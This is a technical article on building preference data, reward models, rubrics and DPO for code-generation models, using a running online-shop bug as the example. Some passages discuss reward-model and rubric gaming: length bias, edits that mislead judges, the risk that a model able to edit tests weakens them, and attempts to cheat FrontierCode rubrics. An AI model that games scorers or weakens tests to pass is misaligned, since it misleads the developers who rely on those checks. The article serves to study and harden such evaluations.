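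The developers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. None of them reported low confidence on any of the three qualities, and they felt surer about security than about efficiency. Comparisons took about 9 minutes for security and efficiency, and 6.8 minutes for correctness. The three judgements on each pair cost an estimated $6.10 at California's minimum wage, which must be well below what experienced developers charge. Even at that wage, they cost about 120,000 times as much as using a small CodeFavor model.

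So it makes sense to spend generalist developers' time on correctness, or on preferences that only people can supply, and to use tools or specialists for security. But a static analyser defined the right answers for the security pairs, and many of those pairs may only require recognising a risky function. The models' near-perfect security scores don't show that a model would find weaknesses the analyser misses.

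### Grades from a model judge

A judge can grade several answers to the same request, and the best and worst become a pair, so the judge doesn't need to rewrite anything. *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and Sahraoui, 2024) applied this method to 10,000 programming instructions, with 2,000 for each of five preferences. These covered following instructions, explaining the code, complexity and efficiency, readability, and coding style, but not correctness or security.

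Four models answered each instruction. They were drawn at random from a pool of 14 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4-Turbo, and each received a short principle to follow, such as advice on readability. GPT-3.5-Turbo then graded the four answers together from 1 to 5 and explained each grade. The highest-graded answer became the chosen one and the lowest the rejected one, with ties broken at random.

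The wording of the criteria matters a great deal. The readability instructions were mostly about comments and documentation. In one example, the judge called an answer's code clear but gave it 2 out of 5 because it had few comments. By that standard, the shop's 60-line patch could win by having a comment above every step. To have a good reason to choose the 12-line patch, a judge would need the repository and a criterion that mentions reuse.

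Weyssow and colleagues used 9,500 of these pairs to train CodeLlama-7B-Instruct with DPO, after SFT on about 100,000 answers written by GPT-4. They kept the other 500 instructions for evaluation, in which a judge graded each answer out of 10 against a reference answer. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and GPT-4-Turbo's answers as references, SFT raised the average from 5.46 to 5.83, and DPO raised it to 7.08. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and the same references, SFT raised the average from 4.72 to 5.84, and DPO added only 0.01.

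It looks as though DPO mostly taught the model GPT-3.5-Turbo's own preferences. It also made the model's programs less correct. The pass rate on HumanEval rose from 37.9% to 51.2% after SFT, then fell to 43.1% after DPO. DPO therefore undid more than half of the gain from SFT, though the final model still beats the original, as Weyssow and colleagues emphasise. The drop isn't very surprising, because GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the code without running it.

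Weyssow and colleagues also didn't compare the judge's grades with people's. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes a way to include human judgement with little effort. The developers who gave feedback preferred criticising one answer to comparing two, so the team collected their critiques and grades on about 1,500 diffs and trained a judge on the good ones. The team then used the judge's scores to create preference pairs for a model that reviews code.

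Grading answers one at a time can waste many of them, because two answers with the same grade don't form a preference pair. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), about half of such judgements ended in ties. Judges in that study also did worse when comments were removed from the code, whereas CodeFavor's models did worse when comments were present. A trainer therefore has to test the chosen judge with and without comments, and watch for biases such as a preference for long answers. Judges are most useful for qualities that are easy to describe but that no tool measures well.

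### Pairs from test results

Tests give the most objective labels. The trainer samples several programs for one task, runs the tests and pairs a program that passes with one that fails. Some methods also time the programs and prefer fast solutions to slow ones. These labels are the natural choice for correctness, and for efficiency if the timing is reliable.

The shop's two patches tie on both counts, so they can't form a pair. If the sample also contains a patch that still crashes, each of the two can be paired with it. Training on those pairs would make the 60-line patch more likely, just as it would the 12-line patch.

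A wrong test does more harm than a tie because it can label the worse patch as the preferred one. Suppose a test expects "1.299,50" to mean 1.2995 because whoever wrote it mistook the dot for a decimal point. A correct patch returns 1299.50 and fails, while a patch that only deletes commas returns 1.2995 and passes. The resulting pair rewards the model for exporting an order of about 1,300 euros as 1.30 euros.

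Tests written by careful people can also be flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name failed. OpenAI deliberately picked hard problems for the audit, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

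Tests written by models can also be unreliable. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that, for four models and three kinds of prompt, 14% to 22% of tests asserted behaviour that the model had made up. A model that reads a buggy program to write its tests may also write tests that expect the buggy behaviour.

### DSTC and unreliable tests

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, tried to get good pairs from a model that writes both the programs and the tests, with no outside help. DSTC runs every program against every test and compares the results. Here is how it would treat three programs for reading the shop's prices, with one wrong test among three:

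| Program | "12,50" is 12.50 | "1.299,50" is 1299.50 | "1.299,50" is 1.2995 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which reads the format correctly | pass | pass | fail |
| B, which only turns the comma into a point | pass | fail | fail |
| C, which deletes commas | fail | fail | pass |

Using the wrong test alone would put C ahead of A. For the chosen side, DSTC takes the program that passes the most tests, A, and the hardest test that A passes, the middle one. For the rejected side, it takes the easiest test that at least one program fails, here "12,50". Among the programs that fail that test, it takes the one that passes the fewest tests overall, C. The wrong test has no effect on this pair.

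DSTC then attaches each selected test to its program, with a sentence stating that the code should pass the test. The chosen answer is therefore a program with a test it passes, and the rejected answer is a program with a test it fails, even if both programs are wrong.

Most of DSTC's preference pairs didn't separate a correct program from an incorrect one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues checked the pairs with tests generated by a much larger model. The chosen program was right and the rejected one wrong in 36.9% of pairs, up from 26.2% with a baseline method. Their figures imply that both programs were wrong in about 46% of DSTC's pairs, both were right in 15%, and only the rejected program was right in about 2%.

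The gains from training were modest. DPO on DSTC's pairs raised StarCoder2-15B-Instruct from 72.0% to 74.4% on HumanEval, or four more problems out of 164. DPO without DSTC lowered it to 70.1%. On MBPP, another set of short exercises, DPO without DSTC did slightly better.

DSTC's voting works only if the model's mistakes differ from one another. If two of the three tests in the table had treated the dot as a decimal point, C would have passed the most tests and been chosen. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that randomly reversing all the test results for a problem 20% of the time during reinforcement learning lowered performance by less than one point on average. But the experiments drew new errors each time the model saw a problem. A wrong test is wrong in the same way every time, so the result offers only limited reassurance here.

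Later work also trains the model that writes the tests. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tests from a trained 4-billion-parameter model improved a larger coding model about as much as tests known to be correct did. *ACE* (2026) trains one model to write programs and another to write tests that expose their faults. Better tests should mean fewer pairs with the preference reversed, but they still can't rank two correct patches.

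For that, a trainer has to combine methods. In the shop's case, the coding model could write several patches, and tests could remove those that don't fix the crash. A critic with access to the repository could then revise the remaining patches to reuse existing code, and the tests could run again on each revision. If both versions pass, the pair can't teach the model to prefer broken code that reads well, unless the tests miss a bug. The critic's opinion is still the only evidence that the revision is better, so it would be useful to have a maintainer review some of the pairs for a few hours.

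## Building reward models and rubrics for code quality

Preference pairs cover only answers that someone has already compared. A trainer needs a scorer to grade new code during training or to choose among several patches.

A scalar reward model, which outputs one number per answer, needs a large set of preference pairs for training. Once trained, it takes little compute to run, because each score requires only a single pass through the model. The score comes without an explanation, so a trainer can't easily tell whether a high score reflects good structure or a lot of comments.

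A model judge needs no preference pairs. The trainer prompts a general language model to assess the code, and the model writes out its reasons before giving a grade. The written reasons make its mistakes easier to find, but the model may have to generate hundreds of tokens for every answer, and its grades are coarse.

A rubric lists what a good answer to one particular task has to do, and a test, a script or a model checks each item. It can specify exactly what a maintainer wants. It also takes by far the most work to create of these scorers, since an expert may spend days on a single task and most of the rubric can't be reused for any other.

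### Themis, a reward model for five criteria

Most reward models for code learn only to tell working programs from broken ones. Paul and colleagues trained Themis, a family of six models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, to judge correctness, speed, memory use, security, and a combined criterion of readability and maintainability. They trained the models on more than 350,000 preference pairs, the largest open collection of code preferences so far.

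Many of the pairs come from commits that changed a single file in openly licensed GitHub projects. For each criterion, language models suggested search terms, and the commits found with them were used to train a small classifier, which then picked out more of the same kind. A commit also had to belong to a merged pull request in a project with at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten issues, and it could not have been reverted later. Several large models then had to agree that the commit had one clear purpose. Finally, a model wrote a request that the newer version of the code would answer.

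The single-purpose rule keeps unrelated changes from distorting the labels. Suppose a commit fixes a crash and also renames twenty variables. If it were used as a readability pair, the reward model might learn to give high readability scores to crash fixes.

The single-file rule is more of a compromise. The shop's 12-line patch would satisfy it, because it edits only the export feature, but a commit that moved the price helper into a shared library would touch several files and be excluded. Many of the decisions that make a codebase easier to maintain involve changes across files, so the maintainability pairs probably favour tidying within a single file.

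All the training commits date from before March 2019, so people wrote practically all of that code. To cover model-written code too, Paul and colleagues planted bugs in models' answers and added these to the training data, along with programming contest solutions that differ in correctness, speed or memory use.

Training had two stages. The models first went twice through about 110,000 general preference pairs, in ordinary language and in code, to learn what people tend to like in an answer, such as relevance and helpfulness. Then they went once through the code preferences. Both stages used the Bradley–Terry penalty with two extra terms:

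penalty = −log sigmoid(r_c − r_r) − λ log p(chosen answer) + μ (r_c + r_r)²

Here r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and λ and μ weight the extra terms. The middle term trains the model to keep predicting the text of the chosen answer while it learns to score. This limits how far its internal representation of code can drift.

The last term keeps scores near zero. Adding 10 to each of two scores, 1.2 and 0.4, leaves the Bradley–Terry part unchanged but raises the square of their sum from 2.56 to about 467. Setting μ to 0.1 or 0.5 squeezed the scores too close together and made the models less accurate. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign on the last term, which would push scores away from zero. This is presumably a typo.

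Removing these two terms lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 89.8% to 87.2%, and removing the first training stage as well lowered it to 85.1%.

### Telling the model what to judge

Themis can also take an instruction that states the criterion, so it can give the same answer a separate score for each one. In training, 65% of the pairs came with an instruction naming one criterion, 20% with a list of all five, and 15% with no instruction. A trainer could score the shop's two patches on correctness, then on readability and maintainability. The correctness scores should be nearly equal, and the 12-line patch should score higher on the other two criteria. To compare the patches on those two, the trainer would have to include the checkout helper in the prompt.

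Naming the criterion in the instruction improved the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on readability and maintainability by a few points. The model chose the better code in 86.1% of the pairs for that criterion when the instruction named it alone, compared with 82.5% when the instruction listed all five criteria and 82.1% for a version trained without instructions. On correctness, the three figures were closer, at 91.8%, 90.9% and 90.6%.

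### Results by criterion and model size

The test set has about 8,900 pairs in C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Some come from existing datasets, and others from commits made between June 2019 and January 2021 in projects that don't appear in the training data. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the better code higher, so guessing would get 50%. The last two rows show earlier models. Athene-RM-70B is a general-purpose model that did best among the existing reward models, and CodeScaler-8B is a reward model that specialises in code.

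| Model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability and maintainability | Security | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis 0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 79.3 |
| Themis 4B | 89.7 | 83.7 | 92.4 | 84.5 | 92.9 | 88.4 |
| Themis 8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 | 89.8 |
| Themis 14B | 92.7 | 86.1 | 94.5 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 91.2 |
| Themis 32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
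| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 81.2 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 79.1 |

The older models judge correctness fairly well but are much weaker on everything else. This is hard to see in their overall scores because more than half of the test pairs concern correctness and only 289 concern memory. For choosing a maintainability scorer, the maintainability score is more useful than the average.

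From the smallest to the largest Themis reward model, accuracy rose by 17 points on correctness, 9 on readability and maintainability, and 5 on speed. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters added 1.5 points on readability and maintainability. A team that checks correctness with tests and needs a reward model only for readability can probably save money by using a mid-sized one, at least for code that wasn't written to exploit it.

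The readability figures may overstate how well Themis judges readability, though. Of the 1,499 pairs for that criterion, 1,371 came from the same kind of commit search as the training data. The projects and dates differ, but both sets use the same method to decide what counts as a readability improvement. Each label also shows only that a project preferred its later version and that several models agreed on the purpose of the change. So the 87.6% figure doesn't measure how often Themis would agree with a maintainer about two competing patches.

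Spreading 50,000 training pairs over all eight programming languages, instead of using Python alone, lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on Python only slightly, from 86.0% to 85.2%, and raised its score on C# from 69.5% to 82.9%.

### Do the criteria interfere with one another?

Paul and colleagues found that a single model trained on five criteria judged each one better than a model trained on that criterion alone, even though speed can conflict with readability, and security with brevity. They trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model on the pairs for each criterion. The difference was largest for readability and maintainability, where the specialist scored 71.1% and the full model 86.1%, and was only one point for speed. The specialists had fewer pairs to learn from, which must explain part of the difference.

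A reward model specialized in correctness scored 62.3% on readability and maintainability, not far above guessing. This suggests that a reward model trained on test results may be a poor measure of general code quality.

The model made by merging the five specialists scored 77.1% overall, more than ten points below a single model trained on everything without instructions. Paul and colleagues suspect this is because the specialists score on different scales. Bradley–Terry training determines only the gaps between scores within one model, so a gap of 2 from one specialist may mean the same as a gap of 0.5 from another. Adding up the outputs of separately trained reward models creates the same problem.

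None of this resolves conflicts between the dimensions of quality. Most of Themis's training pairs concern a single criterion, so it had little training in judging whether a faster but more tangled program is better overall. It can score each criterion separately, but the trainer still has to choose how to weight the scores.

### Ranking long lists and resisting tricks

Choosing the better of two answers is easier than most of what a scorer has to do. For a harder evaluation, Paul and colleagues collected solutions from several open models to a set of contest problems, 40 per problem, and ran them against known tests. They then measured how well each reward model ranked fully correct solutions in its top ten.

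Themis 8B scored 96.3% on the Python problems. Athene-RM-70B, the best of the older models on pairs, scored 29.3%, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, slightly behind it on pairs, scored 91.4%. Accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a scorer will sort a list. Even the largest Themis model put the whole list only roughly in order, with a correlation of about 0.5 between its scores and the test results, where 1 would be a perfect match.

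Another test used pairs of correct and incorrect programs that researchers had altered in ways known to mislead judges. The largest Themis model was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the language, and the 8-billion-parameter model 72% to 75%. The smallest was right 50% to 53% of the time, about the same as guessing, although it had seemed usable on ordinary pairs. A small reward model may be good enough to filter a dataset once, but it seems a bad choice for reinforcement learning, where the policy has thousands of chances to stumble on code that the reward model overrates.

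Both tests concern correctness in contest problems. Nobody has shown that Themis's readability scores are equally hard to fool, and Paul and colleagues didn't train a coding model on any of its scores.

### Judges that give reasons

A general model that reasons in writing about the code does not seem to replace all this training. In the Themis comparison, models that write out a judgement mostly did worse than those that output a number. R3-Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it grades, was right on 45.4% of pairs, and LMUnit, with 72 billion parameters, was right on 27.9%.

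These judges graded each answer separately, which often produces ties, as in *CodeJudgeBench*, and a tie doesn't count as a right choice. Results so far below 50% therefore don't mean that the judges rated bad code above good code. Paul and colleagues blame coarse written grades, and found that judges did even worse with rubrics they generated themselves. Their comparison covered open models of up to 72 billion parameters and no frontier commercial ones, so it is better evidence against small judges that grade answers one at a time than against judges in general.

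Showing the judge two answers side by side removes many ties, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers. To rank 16 patches, a scalar reward model computes 16 scores. A judge that compares every patch with every other needs 120 comparisons, or 240 if the trainer repeats each one in the opposite order to cancel a preference for the answer shown first. The judge may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as people can.

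The information given to a judge can matter as much as the choice of model. Most judges in BigCodeReward improved substantially when they received execution results, such as screenshots of the finished page. Zhuo and colleagues found no obvious difference between open and commercial models. They were confident enough in this method to build AutoCodeArena, a ranking in which a model judge replaces the voters.

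Screenshots help a judge assess new websites and games, but they would not help with the shop's two patches. For those, the judge needs the repository. A trainer should decide what evidence would convince a careful human reviewer, then check that the judge receives it. A judge with the right evidence is a sensible choice for a criterion that is easy to describe but has no training pairs yet. Its written reasons also make it easier to check a sample of its judgements by hand.

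### Turning a maintainer's standards into a rubric

A judge told only to assess "maintainability" has to guess what a project's maintainers care about. FrontierCode, a benchmark, gives the judge a list of those things instead. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, released its first version in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers turned work from their own projects into 150 tasks across 36 repositories, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark, and each comes with the project's usual guidelines on testing and style.

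The maintainers sorted their criteria into blockers and non-blockers. A blocker is a criterion a patch must meet before they would merge it, such as producing the right result or editing only the files it should. Non-blockers cover things like naming, type safety and readability, where a maintainer might mention a problem in review but still merge the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

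Suppose the online shop's maintainer writes a rubric for the comma bug that gives 4 points for correct exports, 2 for a useful new test, 3 for calling the existing helper and 1 for clear names. The 12-line patch meets all four criteria and scores 100%. The 60-line patch fails only the reuse criterion, so it scores 70% if reuse is a non-blocker and zero if reuse is a blocker. The maintainer has to make that choice explicitly, whereas a preference pair would record only that the maintainer preferred the shorter patch.

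Some criteria need nothing more than ordinary tests or a command that runs the project's build and style checks. For others, Lu and colleagues use four less common methods:

- **Reverse tests** run the agent's own tests on the *original* code, where they have to fail. If the agent's new test for "1.299,50" passes before the bug is fixed, it doesn't test for the bug.
- **Scope checks** limit which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add. A model can also check that the edits stay within, say, one function.
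- **Adapted tests** allow for different designs. A model edits the reference tests to fit the names and error messages in the agent's solution, and the tests then run as usual.
- **Model-graded criteria** handle style and structure. A model compares the patch with one written requirement, and the patch passes if its grade reaches a threshold.

Adapted tests address the flaw that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where a correct patch could fail because of a function's name. However, a model that can edit tests might also weaken them. Reverse tests have a gap too, since a test may fail on the original code only because it always fails or because it calls a function that doesn't exist there yet. It therefore makes sense to also check that the agent's tests pass on the new code, and to look at why they failed on the old code.

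A line limit would flag the shop's 60-line patch even if nobody noticed the copied logic. It would also flag a 12-line fix with 50 lines of good tests, unless the maintainer counts tests separately.

### A warning in two halves

One FrontierCode task shows the kind of fault that these rubrics can find and tests can't. It comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that printed warnings in many places. The agent must write a function, LOG_WARNING(), that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, and then use it for every warning in the codebase.

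The maintainer wanted every line of a multi-line warning to go through the new LOG_WARNING() function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line only and sent the rest directly to std::cerr, C++'s standard error stream. LOG_WARNING() currently also prints to standard error, so the user sees the same text either way, and both versions pass the same tests.

The difference would appear if someone later changed LOG_WARNING() to write to a file. The first line of each long warning would go to the file, but the rest would still appear on the screen. The shop's copied helper carries a similar risk. The fault is a blocker under the rubric, so any patch that contains it scores zero.

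A score of zero is debatable. Some maintainers would merge the patch and fix the few lines themselves, and METR's study found that maintainers often refuse patches that their own projects had accepted. A rubric applies one maintainer's standard consistently, but that isn't evidence that others share it. The task description did include an instruction to use the function for every warning, so the case for a blocker is stronger than if this were only a matter of taste.

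### Attempts to cheat the rubric

Before a task enters FrontierCode, its author must try to pass it with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. If that solution passes, the rubric has a gap. The author then writes a correct solution that looks quite different from the reference, to check that the rubric isn't too rigid to accept it. Lu and colleagues also have Devin look for ways to cheat.

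The next step is calibration, in which the author writes four solutions of different quality, meant to spread over the range from 0 to 100%. This tests whether the score separates a fair solution from a good one, which pass-or-fail checks don't test. For the comma bug, the four might be a patch that still crashes on some prices, the 60-line copy, a patch that calls the helper but has no test, and the 12-line patch with a test. If the second and third got the same score, the maintainer would have to decide whether they are equally good, and change the weights if not.

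An experienced lead and a Cognition researcher then review each task, and researchers solve a random selection themselves. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, based on Cognition's own analysis of agents' attempts. They describe the improvement in one place as fewer wrong solutions accepted, and in another as fewer wrong verdicts overall, whether accepting wrong solutions or rejecting correct ones.

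### FrontierCode's scores

The first results, from June 2026, are now mainly of historical interest. Each model attempted each task five times at every level of reasoning effort, and its score is its average at the level where it did best.

| Model (June 2026) | All 150 tasks | Hardest 100 | Hardest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% | 34.3% | 13.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37% | 16% | 3.8% |

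GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. The tasks come from public projects, so an agent with internet access may be able to find the original fix. According to *FrontierCode 1.1*, the research organisation Epoch AI's page tracking the benchmark, version 1.1 addresses this by giving zero to any run that consulted a source containing the solution, while still allowing ordinary internet use.

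Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, draws on 55% more repositories and includes more security and performance work. Compared with version 1.1, its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. It also emphasises thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug that also exists in a neighbouring function, the agent should fix it there too without being told.

| Model | Version 2.0 (%) | Version 1.1 (%) | Difference in points |
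|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a higher score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

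The models are much further apart on version 2.0. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, because version 2.0 has 43% more blockers per task and a patch has to clear them all. Suppose a strong model clears each blocker 95% of the time, independently. It clears all the blockers in 77% of tasks that have five, and in 70% of tasks that have seven. A weaker model that clears each blocker 85% of the time falls from 44% to 32%, which is a loss of more than a quarter of its successes, compared with about a tenth for the strong model. Kimi K3's drop from 44.2% to 17.7% therefore doesn't mean that its code is less than half as good on the new tasks. The tasks are also larger, and the published scores don't separate the effect of task size from that of the extra blockers.

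Benchmark scores from different sources aren't interchangeable. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, for example, uses its own version of FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each.

Making the rubrics also turned up faults in code that projects had already merged. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one in the original pull request. An auditing agent found a security vulnerability in one of the originals, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Anyone using that merged code as the ideal answer would have included the vulnerability in their training data.

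### Using rubrics to train agents

FrontierCode is a benchmark whose tasks Cognition keeps private so that models can't learn the answers. Model developers can apply to have their models tested, but anyone who wants to train an agent against similar rubrics has to write their own. At 40 hours per task, writing 1,000 tasks would take 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work for one person.

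Much of a rubric doesn't need an expert, though. Reverse tests, style checks and limits on which files a patch may touch work in almost any repository with little preparation. Other requirements recur from task to task. Cognition's list of things that users expect but seldom ask for includes reusing existing abstractions, following the repository's conventions and writing tests that catch real bugs. A maintainer could describe these requirements once for a whole repository, with examples of good and bad changes, and write detailed rubrics only for tasks where the design is hard.

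The scoring rule may also need to change. A benchmark can give zero to every patch that fails a blocker, but in training, an agent learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail a blocker and get the same reward. One remedy is to give an automatic zero only to code that doesn't work and deduct heavily for failing the other blockers. The shop's 60-line patch would then score less than the 12-line patch but more than a patch that still crashes.

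A trainer will probably want all three scorers. Tests and automatic checks can remove broken patches first. A scalar reward model can then score the remaining answers, since it is the only affordable option for hundreds of thousands of them, and a judge with access to the repository can examine the close calls. The expert rubrics are most valuable on a few dozen tasks that are never used for training, where they can show whether the cheaper scorers' results still match the maintainers' judgements.

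### Length and other shallow cues

A reward model learns whatever predicts the labels, and some good predictors have nothing to do with quality. For example, bug fixes often add lines, because a programmer inserts a check or handles a special case. Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in 70% of the training pairs. A reward model could then ignore everything but length, score the longer answer 0.85 higher in every pair, and reduce its average loss from 0.69, the result of guessing, to 0.61. Training favours this shortcut until the model learns a better predictor, and even then the model may keep some preference for longer patches.

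Model judges have their own shallow preferences, such as the preference for comments in the work by Weyssow and colleagues. Stating a criterion in the prompt doesn't necessarily protect a scorer either. Paul and colleagues cite research suggesting that reward models with such prompts are easier to manipulate.

Overall accuracy can hide a bias towards length. For example, a reward model might be right on 90% of pairs when the better answer is longer, but on only 60% when it is shorter. Its accuracy would be 84% on a test set where the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, and 66% on one where the longer answer is better in 20%. A trainer should therefore report accuracy separately for the two groups, along with the accuracy of always picking the longer answer on the same pairs. A reward model that barely beats that rule has learned little beyond a preference for length. Balancing the training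 data so that the longer answer wins about half the time for each criterion removes much of the incentive to favour longer answers.

A more direct test is to edit an answer in a way that shouldn't improve its score, and see whether the score goes up. Some useful edits are:

- adding comments that only repeat what the code does
- adding unused functions, or splitting one clear line into five
- adding a false comment, such as a claim that the code has passed a security review
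- stating that a senior engineer wrote the code, since a similar label swayed human reviewers in the Microsoft experiment

When a judge compares two answers, swapping their order should change its verdict from "first" to "second", or vice versa. Repeating the comparison several times is also useful, because it shows how often the verdict changes with the same input.

The score also has to reflect the differences that do matter. To test for the fault in the shop's longer patch, a trainer can take merged changes that call an existing function and make a second version of each, with the function's code copied in place of the call. Both versions behave identically and pass the same tests, so correctness can't explain a difference in their scores. The copied version is usually longer, so the trainer should pad some of the originals with harmless comments until the lengths match. If the original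 scores higher only about half the time, the trainer can first try adding the existing function's source to the scorer's prompt.

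## Training on preference pairs with DPO

DPO trains the coding model directly on preference pairs and doesn't have to run any code during training. *RAPO-Sol* (2026) uses DPO for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, because many of its samples depend on libraries and compiler versions that are hard to rebuild.

According to *Mellum* (2025), JetBrains also used DPO on its commercial code completion model, which still wrote verbose code and useless stubs after SFT. The developers sampled several completions for each input, had a model judge score them, and trained on the good and bad ones. They report that the code became more compact and readable.

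### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that RLHF already used. Let x be a request and y an answer with reward r(x, y). The policy gives that answer the probability π(y|x), and the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, gives it π_ref(y|x). RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

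The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as the policy's probabilities move further from the reference model's. β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized.

If the policy could take any probabilities at all, the best choice would be

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the objective for one request can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when it is zero, which means that π equals π\*.

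The best policy therefore shifts the reference model's probabilities towards answers with high rewards. In the earlier shop example, the 12-line patch scored 1.2 and the 60-line patch scored 0.4. With β = 1, the odds of writing the 12-line patch rather than the 60-line one grow by a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2. With β = 0.1, they grow by a factor of e^8, or nearly 3,000.

Computing Z(x) would mean adding up terms for every possible program, which is hopeless. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward:

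r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Let y_w be the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Putting the policy in training in place of π\* turns the usual penalty, −log P(chosen beats rejected), into the DPO loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))])

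Training minimises this loss averaged over all pairs. The policy also serves as a reward model, since an answer's implied reward is β times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training.

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the 12-line patch and −3 for the 60-line patch. The short patch is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the long one is about a twentieth as likely.

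- margin = 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5
- loss = −log sigmoid(0.5) ≈ 0.474
- gradient weight = sigmoid(−0.5) ≈ 0.378

The weight determines how strongly the next update raises the log-probability of the short patch and lowers that of the long one. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 because the policy and the reference model are identical at first. If the two log-ratios above were swapped, the weight would be 0.622, and at a margin of 3 it would be only 0.047. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or barely gets right. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

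In the original DPO paper's experiments, DPO matched or beat a standard form of RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding a dialogue. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved code.

### When SFT is enough

The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in a pair, so it can fall to zero while the preferred answer becomes *less* likely. *Aligning with Human Coding Preferences for Improving Code Generation* (Yin, Ni and Yang, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only training pair has the first as the preferred answer and the second as the rejected one. A policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero because the rejected answer has a probability of zero, but most of the probability is now on the third answer,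 which nobody judged. SFT on the first answer reaches zero loss only when that answer has a probability of 1.

Yin and colleagues saw something similar in real models. They trained three small models on 2,500 pairs about correctness or efficiency and tracked the probabilities of several answers to 500 of the requests. SFT raised the probability of the preferred answer, but DPO lowered the probability of every kind of answer they tracked, even when it followed SFT. Earlier research had found that the lost probability goes to whichever answer was already most probable.

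They predicted from this that the best method depends on the preference. If a test can confirm that the preferred answer is as good as possible, as with correctness, SFT should be enough, and DPO may only lower that answer's probability. For speed, the preferred answer is only the fastest found so far. SFT would train the model to reproduce that answer, whereas SFT followed by DPO could let it produce a faster one. This second argument is weaker, because nothing in the loss ensures that the answer the model previously gave the most probability is any faster.

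Yin and colleagues tested the idea on six preferences. The group with a verifiable best answer contained correctness, security and the absence of "code smells" (patterns that suggest deeper problems), all of which can be judged as pass or fail. They put efficiency, complexity and conciseness, which are measured on a scale, in the other group.

The data came from APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests. Yin and colleagues kept 500 problems for the final evaluation. For another 4,500, they combined the solutions supplied with APPS with new ones from three larger models. Each efficiency pair matched the most efficient correct solution to a problem with the least efficient one, and the complexity and conciseness pairs likewise matched solutions at opposite extremes. For security, they planted vulnerabilities in working code. They built between 3,145 and 9,077 pairs per preference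 and trained six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

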